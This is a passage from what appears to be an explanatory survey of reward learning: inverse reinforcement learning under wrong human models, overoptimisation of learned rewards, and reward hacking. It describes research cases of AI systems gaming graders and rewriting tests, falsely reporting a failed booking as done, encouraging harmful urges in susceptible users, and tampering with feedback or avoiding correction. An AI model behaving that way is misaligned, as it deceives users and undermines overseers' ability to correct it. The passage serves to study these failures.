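Simplicity can therefore favour the sensible explanation over the others by a small constant at most. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the last three, though this is a conjecture. A sensible explanation has to state how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even a perfect record of behaviour, which would include what someone would pay for chocolate, would not include how much of that price is a mistake.

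The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language where the character "0" stood for the sensible explanation, that explanation would be the simplest, but choosing a language because it gives the right answer would amount to assuming the answer. The proof assumes a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve this problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the last three rows, but not mixtures of them.

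Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. No observation could establish these assumptions. For example, assuming that people who sit down to play chess usually want to win is enough to make the first row the best explanation. The theorem is therefore no objection to IRL as researchers practise it, since they always make such assumptions, including Boltzmann rationality. But it implies that data alone cannot correct these assumptions, so it matters how wrong they can be before the inferred goals are badly wrong.

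### Small mistakes about people

In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with wrong models, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe someone who goes to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes she knew it was closed would infer that she wanted a walk rather than a drink. If someone keeps forgetting his password, the system might infer that he intends to keep resetting it.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. She loses 1 point for doing the work, and the system has to infer what the finished paper is worth to her. A fully rational person would write it on the first day or never. After six idle days, a model that assumed rationality plus random noise assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to Alice than the effort. When she finished it on the last day, the model treated the whole episode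 as noise and returned roughly to its original estimate. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate benefits and drawbacks too much weight. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper.

A system can also predict behaviour well and still be wrong about goals. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring work will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A system that models her goal correctly could be right every day, but it will score worse if it gets the details wrong on two days. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a correct model of her goal should also help to predict how she works, which would give it an advantage. They call this reasonable, but point out that language models which treated text as a plain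 sequence of words had predicted text better than models built on grammatical trees.

A robot can also be mistaken about which options a person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who cannot judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that thinks she compared both will learn that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case they found, the person's choice is the worst, under her true reward, of the options the robot thinks she had, so the robot learns the opposite of what she wants. Other mistakes about options did much less harm, so the researchers suggest that designers who are unsure which options people had should lean towards the less harmful mistakes.

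*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that some biases make a person's goals easier to infer for a system that knows about them, while others make them harder to infer. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than any of these differences between biases did. In one example, a person who looks only four steps ahead takes a reward at the bottom of a grid because she can't see the one at the top. A system that assumes she sees both infers that the bottom reward is nearly as good as the top one, or better.

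### When the damage is bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, better models of people do not lead to better inferences about rewards. When actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a model can be as close as we like to a person's true behaviour in every situation and still lead to an inferred reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. They prove this by constructing a person whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. She might, for example, be strangely drawn to one precise steering angle but not to the angles right beside it. They consider such a person unlikely in practice.

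They also prove a more hopeful result:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

θ* stands for the numbers that define the person's true reward, and θ̃ for the numbers the system infers. D is the average KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, over the situations she actually meets. The constant c measures how strongly each choice favours some rewards over others. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving D halves this limit.

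This bound requires a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead her to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition. They also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

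In their tests, simulated people crossed small grids while underestimating the risk of slipping or caring too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally as the system's model of the person became less accurate. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the system's model from near-perfect play towards how these people played, its estimate of what they were aiming for steadily improved. These results are encouraging, but in each task the system had to infer only one unknown number, either the value of a goal or the position of the pad.

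Skalse and Abate allow far more complicated rewards and reach a more pessimistic conclusion, though their 2022 paper contains one positive result. Suppose that in every situation a person takes each action at least occasionally and the best action most often. With unlimited data, a system that assumes Boltzmann rationality will then infer a reward whose best policy is also best for her, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. But a procrastinator who puts off work on most days doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a beginner who usually falls for the same trap. If developers want the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, and not just identify the best one, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the value of β.

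The discount rate γ, which sets how much a person values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now, causes more trouble. If we assign any number Φ(s) to each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, behaviour doesn't change, because over a whole sequence the additions cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting state. But if the calculation uses γ₁ and the true discount rate is γ₂, every arrival in a state s′ leaves a remainder of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), discounted for the delay. With rates of 0.99 and 0.98 and a Φ of 1,000, this is up to 10 points per visit. Because Φ can be as large as we like, two reward functions that produce identical behaviour at one discount rate can conflict sharply at another.

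Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use this fact to show that even a tiny mistake about the discount rate removes any guarantee of a small error. They measure error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. For the standard models, there is no guarantee that the error will be below 0.5, which they consider very large. The same holds for tiny mistakes about how actions affect the world. They also show that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, very small changes in observed behaviour can almost completely reverse the inferred reward. This can happen because two people who barely care about an outcome behave almost identically even if their preferences are opposite. The scale doesn't measure how strongly people care, so confusing these two people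 results in a very large error.

These theorems do not contradict the results of Hong and colleagues. Skalse and Abate study what a system can guarantee for every possible reward function, including those with an enormous Φ, which the grid and spacecraft tasks exclude. They acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards could remove some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is still among those allowed. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, as Hong and colleagues do, because two rewards can be very close by that measure and still rank every policy in opposite order. The bound of Hong and colleagues can also be too loose to help. When the system is wrong about the discount rate, their formula for an agent with five actions, rewards of at most 1 point, and rates of 0.99 and 0.98 limits D to 500, although a D of 1 is already a large disagreement.

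### People infer each other's goals

People constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. An AI could perhaps acquire the same assumptions by learning to predict such judgements. But it would then treat human judgements about mistakes as correct, as black-box methods do, and would inherit any errors in them.

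These judgements also vary between people and over time. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also affect how people describe their own values. A system would need a way to select whose account of a mistake to use, and which of that person's accounts if they change their mind.

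A system could instead look at how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet with a very strong hand, although her opponent is behaving as if his is even stronger. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. We could tell these motives apart by reading her decision procedure to see whether it used the cards or the opponent's behaviour, but we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent cards, confidence and winning.

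### Using several kinds of evidence

Skalse and Abate suggest combining IRL with other sources of data. Different kinds of evidence go wrong in different ways, so one kind can be used to correct another. For example, Alice's behaviour suggests that she doesn't care about her paper, but she would probably say that she does. Procrastination affects what she does more than what she says, while a wish to look hard-working affects what she says.

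This is useful in practice, but it does not avoid the impossibility result. A complete policy includes everything a person would say or rate, so all five explanations of the chess player also account for her saying "I wanted to win." The system still needs an assumption about how words relate to goals. In the discussion of his post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Armstrong gives the example of someone who says at gunpoint that she is perfectly happy. A sensible model treats this as a lie, but a model that assumes people are always rational infers that she enjoys being threatened. Combining evidence also fails when every source contains the same error. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a drug works will buy it, praise it and rate it highly.

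In 2019, Rohin Shah and co-authors tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

### Settling for narrower goals

Much of the difficulty comes from trying to infer everything a person values. In the same discussion, a commenter who had worked on IRL said it is meant to learn short-term, instrumental preferences, such as which route someone wants to take, and that people would then use AI assistants to help with larger questions, including what they value. Christiano agrees that simple models of human error work in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally. He thinks they can handle driving from one place to another but probably not designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

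Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, expected AI assistants to help first with activities that people understand mathematically, such as proofs and chess. He thought moral philosophy would be among the last, because people can't say how they would recognise a correct answer. The people in charge might then have very capable machines and mistaken ideas about their own values. Christiano accepted that AI might speed up technology more than philosophy, but thought Dai overestimated the difference. He preferred to treat this as a separate problem from controlling AI, and tentatively expected philosophical mistakes to do only modest damage over what would feel like the next century.

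## Optimising a learned reward too hard

Even for a narrow goal, such as writing a good summary, developers have to train a policy on a learned reward model. This can go wrong even if the reward model is accurate on average. Developers usually test the reward model on answers like the ones it learned from, but training the policy changes which answers it gives, and the kinds of answers that the reward model overrates become more common.

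Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy so much that the thing it stands for gets worse. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### One bad answer in a thousand

In this invented example, a policy can give three answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Share before training | Learned reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 1 | 1 |
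| B | 0.399 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.001 | 6 | −5 |

The reward model scores A and B correctly but overrates C by 11 points. The policy gives C only once in a thousand answers, so the average error is 0.011 points. If developers tested the reward model on random pairs of the policy's answers, C would appear in about one pair in 500.

The next table applies the RLHF formula with weaker and weaker penalties. In this formula, each new share is proportional to the starting share times e^(reward/β). The last column gives the KL divergence from the starting policy in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

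| | Share of C | Mean learned reward | Mean true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 1.0% | 1.57 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| β = 1 | 8.1% | 2.00 | 1.11 | 0.39 |
| β = 0.5 | 86.1% | 5.42 | −4.05 | 5.60 |

A little optimisation helps because it mostly replaces A with B, but with more optimisation, C dominates. A developer who watched only the learned reward would see steady improvement throughout. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting policy in the formula as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. At β = 0.5, C's score multiplies its share by about 163,000 before rescaling, which easily outweighs a prior of one in a thousand.

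Stricter testing would not rule out such cases. If the reward model overrates one answer by E points and that answer has a starting share of q, the average error is only q·E. Whatever average error the developers accept, a rare enough answer will keep the error below that limit, and hard enough optimisation will still make that answer dominate. Low training error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, the true value a policy loses compared with the best possible one.

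A low average error limits the loss if no answer is too rare. Suppose every answer has a starting share of at least q, and the average error is ε. The errors on any two answers then add up to at most ε/q, so the answer with the highest learned reward is at most ε/q points worse than the best answer. In the example, this limit is 11 points, which is more than the 7 points between the true values. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 points, developers would need an average error of 0.0001. The problem is much harder for language models, because most texts they could produce are far rarer than one in a thousand.

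### The measured curves

Measuring overoptimisation precisely would take a very large number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they treated its scores as the true ones. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

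They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

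Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

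Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score achieved at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

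They attribute part of the gap between the proxy score and the true score to random noise, because some answers score well by luck. The simple kind of noise they analyse slows the rise in the true score but never makes it fall. They think the true score falls mainly because of answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

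These experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, so they are now dated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted later methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the true score, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Neither study measures the further gap between the labels and what people want, because both used a model in place of the human judge.

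### Rare but enormous errors

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy among answers that the reward model scores accurately enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when this works in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, writing the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct), with c > 0, as t grows, as with financial returns.

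If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, some policies have a learned reward as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like, but are no better than the starting policy. They give answers with extremely high scores, but only very rarely. For instance, suppose the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that exceeds 1,000 in 1 per cent of its answers raises the average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. One that exceeds a million in one answer out of 100,000 raises the average by at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e^(−t), which is light-tailed, either policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

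In the light-tailed case, the policy's true value grows without bound as the penalty weakens, provided that the true value has no upper limit and the error is independent of it. Kwa and colleagues illustrate what can happen when the error is not independent with a reward model that errs only on mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers, and further optimisation does not produce excellent ones.

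They also examined two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed except in one ambiguous test on random text. A search for text with unusually high scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best example in 1 per cent of answers would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so they could not rule out worse cases.

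If real reward models have light-tailed errors, the theorem seems to conflict with the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and true value are not independent, so answers that exploit the reward model also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. Developers could cap the reward to prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but a cap works poorly when outcomes vary enormously in value. A stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

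### Staying close to an imitator

How well the penalty protects also depends on what the policy has to stay close to. For language models, this is usually a model that predicts what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to a model that predicts a trusted person's actions and still behave in ways that the person never would.

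Suppose a trusted engineer never deletes backups, but a model trained to imitate her gives deletion a one-in-a-thousand chance because it has too little data to rule this out. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the engineer, because the policy sometimes does something she never does. Training ensures that an imitator allows for what the trusted person does, but not that it rules out actions the person never takes.

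The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and halves an explanation's prior weight for each extra bit of program length. Any explanation that fits the data so far can be altered by adding the rule "after event E, do whatever earns a very high reward". If E has never happened, both versions fit the data equally well, so the imitator must give the altered version at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, where Δ is the number of bits needed to add the rule. A policy that waits for E and then pursues reward therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits. If Δ is 30, the limit is about 21 nats for everything the policy does after E, however many actions it takes.

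More data barely helps, because as the record grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

In their experiment, a policy played a teacher talking with a student, and a second program rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the teacher's starting policy. The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because the student then also fell silent and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, it did this less consistently. The number e^10 is about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher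 who keeps answering with silence. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat one in about 89 per cent of comparisons.

The experiment shows that a small budget can allow a lasting switch to simple, unhelpful behaviour. It does not confirm the whole theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, and no real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which considers every plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of those models is accurate, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action, so a system that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the person. When the models' probabilities differ too much, the system requests help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and staying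 close to human behaviour would limit how far the system could surpass people.

### Combining several reward models

Another defence is to change the reward itself by combining several reward models. If they make different mistakes, an answer that one scores too highly may get a lower score from the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random starting settings and the order of the training data. They compared the average score with two conservative estimates, the lowest of the five scores and the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

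When a gold model was the judge and a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, the conservative estimates prevented overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, even with 12,500 answers to choose from, but averaging alone did not. In reinforcement learning, the conservative estimates also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

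*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data and reached a more cautious conclusion. Its reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from separate pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Combining models from separate pretraining runs worked better than combining models that shared their pretraining, because models with shared pretraining had more errors in common. Some errors remained in every model. Summarisers wrote too little when trained for factual accuracy and too much when trained for quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

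Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding more judges eventually stops helping. If each of J judges has an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share. If every judge overrates confident answers by two points, their scores are the same as they would be if those answers really were two points better, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Conservative estimates based on disagreement therefore miss shared errors, and developers need outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer, to detect them.

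Afrin and Shihab also bound the quality lost when the judges pick the best-scoring of K answers. If the judges' combined error is no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, the expected loss compared with the truly best answer is at most 2√(2v·log K), where v bounds the spread of that error. Going from 32 answers to 1,024 raises this maximum by about 41 per cent. The result does not cover a policy trained against the judges unless their errors remain limited as the policy adapts.

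The researchers tested five judges on school mathematics problems, where a program could check the final answer. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. On 120 test problems, choosing answers by the judges' average score gave a correct answer 10 per cent of the time, whereas perfect selection from the same answers would have reached about 37 per cent. Using all five judges gave slightly better results than using one and greatly reduced the overestimation of the chosen answers. Two more conservative methods, taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement, did no better than a plain average. This is weak evidence against them, because the model solved only 3 per cent of the problems per attempt and the test had little power to detect differences. On open-ended prompts, two further judges that the researchers had kept aside as quality checks tended to rank answers in opposite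 orders (a correlation of −0.21), which suggests that outside evidence can be hard to find when answers can't be checked exactly.

### Collecting fresh ratings

The usual practice of refitting the reward model on new comparisons also helps. In the three-answer example, people who rated 100 of the starting policy's answers would probably never see C. After training with β = 1, about eight answers in 100 would be C, so raters could mark it down before the next round.

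Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round. Splitting a distance d into k rounds of training, each with a new reward model, adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore add as much to the score as going from two to four.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a simulated gold model. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the gains began to level off after three, and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for the policy to improve.

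Fresh ratings may also come too late to correct a reward model's errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that a system may find new errors faster than people can correct them. New ratings also cannot correct mistakes that the raters fail to notice.

### Gaming automated graders

Replacing human raters with AI judges or answer-checking programs avoids mistakes caused by fatigue, but a policy can still score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how it happens. A policy may add length, polite phrases or formatting that graders tend to reward. It may also invent a chain of reasoning for a guessed answer, exploit a particular judge's blind spots, or rewrite the tests meant to check its code.

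Exact checkers prevent only some of these hacks. A program that compares final answers cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess, and a test suite covers only the cases its authors included. Wang and colleagues propose that reward hacking happens because every grader compresses many human aims into a simpler score, so very different answers can receive the same mark. This hypothesis would explain why similar problems appear with human ratings, AI judges and automatic tests. Yang and colleagues add that feedback becomes more open to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence, for instance when a model's own confidence serves as the reward.

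Gaming also complicates tests of what AI systems can do. METR, which runs such tests, described its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

More capable graders might leave fewer errors to exploit, but high average performance has not reliably made AI systems hard to exploit. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Training the opponent took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of the program. The researchers had chosen Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since winning requires withstanding an opponent.

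## Systems that learn to influence their evaluators

A system's answers can influence the person evaluating them, so the system can raise its score by changing what that person believes or wants instead of improving its work. Suppose an AI assistant tries to book a flight and the booking tool returns an error. An honest report will probably earn a thumbs-down. To avoid that, the assistant could mislead the user into believing the flight is booked, or talk her out of the trip so that she no longer wants the flight. If it can access the rating software, it could also change her thumbs-down to a thumbs-up.

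Training responds only to the recorded rating, so it rewards all three as if they were good work. They need different remedies, though. Showing the user the tool's log would expose the lie, but it wouldn't protect the ratings database or stop the assistant from talking her out of the trip.

In *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, Christiano calls the general difficulty the problem of maximisation, because the system looks for the highest-scoring answers, which may not be good. Besides manipulation and seizing the reward channel, he mentions credible threats to retaliate for a low rating. A threat can work even on an evaluator who knows the answer is bad. He thinks these problems become more serious when people judge an action by waiting to see how it turns out, but they also arise when people only read an argument.

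### Wrong answers that raters approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people of false answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote Python programs. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked and could write and run their own tests. The raters, 35 for the passages and 10 for the programs, all had relevant experience and earned more for correct judgements.

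For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on human judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program.

RLHF raised raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share of outputs that were correct. The last two columns of the table cover only cases where the model was wrong both before and after RLHF.

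| Task and training reward | Raters' error rate before | After | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the specialised reward model, raters did worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not trying less hard. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote tangled programs that raters found hard to read. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote, but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

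In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of this to major bugs in the experiment. In the reading task, the reward models scored arguments without the passage, so they could not reward correctness. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, which was too little to settle the question in about 88 per cent of cases, so it could do little except guess and argue well. They reran the training with the general reward model, this time supplying whole passages, using a newer language model and having it reason before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy above 70 per cent.

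They also tried cutting the passages again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising as accuracy fell did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. Wen's team replied that raters in a hurry cannot check a long passage either, and that such cuts are common in reinforcement learning software.

The critics did not repeat the human tests, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these models still stands. But the reading task is poor evidence about RLHF when the reward model has the information it needs. The programming task is stronger evidence. The code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in that task, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models became more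 accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Together, these results most likely mean that RLHF teaches persuasion when the reward depends on how convincing an answer is and hardly at all on whether it is right. How often commercial training rewards answers this way is unknown.

### A few susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied user ratings, which cost companies nothing to collect. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the chat model on these ratings over several rounds.

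The failed flight booking comes from one of the four settings Williams and colleagues studied. The model learned to claim that bookings had succeeded, and sometimes to cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic if every user reacts that way.

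They therefore asked what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. In a therapy-like setting, users described a harmful urge, and some rated the chatbot more highly when it encouraged them to act on it. The background text implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

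An invented example shows how a small minority of susceptible users can affect what a model learns. Suppose good advice gets a thumbs-up from 90 per cent of ordinary users and 30 per cent of susceptible ones, while encouragement gets one from 10 per cent of ordinary users and 90 per cent of susceptible ones. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, giving everyone good advice gets 88.8 per cent approval and giving everyone encouragement gets 11.6 per cent. A model that can tell the groups apart can give good advice to ordinary users and encouragement to susceptible ones, which gets 90 per cent. The gain is only 1.2 points, but nothing in training counteracts it, and a developer looking at average approval would see a slight improvement.

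Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible. The researchers also added ordinary safety data to the training. Even when this made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful advice, although it improved the model's scores on those tests.

All the users were simulated, and the 2 per cent result comes only from the therapy setting. Paid raters should also be harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answer. But a chatbot with a memory of past conversations has a good deal of information about its user, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025 included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

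### Tampering with the feedback

Neither experiment gave the model a way to alter the ratings themselves. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses when an agent would have a reason to do so. It distinguishes the intended reward function, with parameters Θ\*, from the one running at time t, with parameters Θₜ. In state Sₜ the agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), but the user cares about R(Sₜ; Θ\*). Feedback is supposed to bring Θₜ closer to Θ\*. Feedback tampering means interfering with that process, for instance by avoiding a user who would correct the reward function, or by forging an update.

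To find the agent's incentives, they draw arrows from causes to effects. An agent can gain from influencing something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Here, there are two kinds of chain:

- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward

Users want the agent to earn reward by doing the task, so that its actions affect the reward through the state of the world. An agent that tampers affects the reward through a different causal chain. If a diagram has no such chain, the agent has no incentive to tamper, but the presence of one shows only that an incentive is possible.

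Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks and penalizing diamonds. If the agent visits the user, she corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two squares that flip the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The best plan for an ordinary reinforcement learner is to make both values +1 and push everything into the goal area. With one diamond and one rock there, it receives 2 points per step, while the intended reward is 0.

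One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from changing its future reward function to give higher rewards. But if the agent foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to prevent the correction. In the grid, it therefore avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A variant that plans as though its reward function would never change accepts the correction and ends up collecting diamonds.

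### Feedback that the agent cannot steer

Everitt and colleagues also consider uninfluenceable learning processes, in which the reward function the agent expects to learn doesn't depend on its actions. In one version, direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward and treats feedback only as evidence about what that reward is.

Suppose the agent thinks that the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and that her messages are right 90 per cent of the time. If she sends "diamonds", its confidence that she wants diamonds rises to 90 per cent. If the agent forges the same message, its confidence should stay at 50 per cent, because it could have written "diamonds" whatever she wanted, so it gains nothing from the forgery. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence feedback is to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, but it could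 also lead the agent to interrogate the user by force.

This approach works only if the agent has the right account of how feedback relates to the user's wishes. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn this account from data, and the designers have to supply it. Boltzmann rationality, one assumption they might use, describes a person who makes choices with random errors, so it does not cover messages the agent has forged. An agent that assumed every message came from the user would treat its own forgeries as evidence of what the user wants. Armstrong and Mindermann found that inferring goals from behaviour requires assumptions for the same reason.

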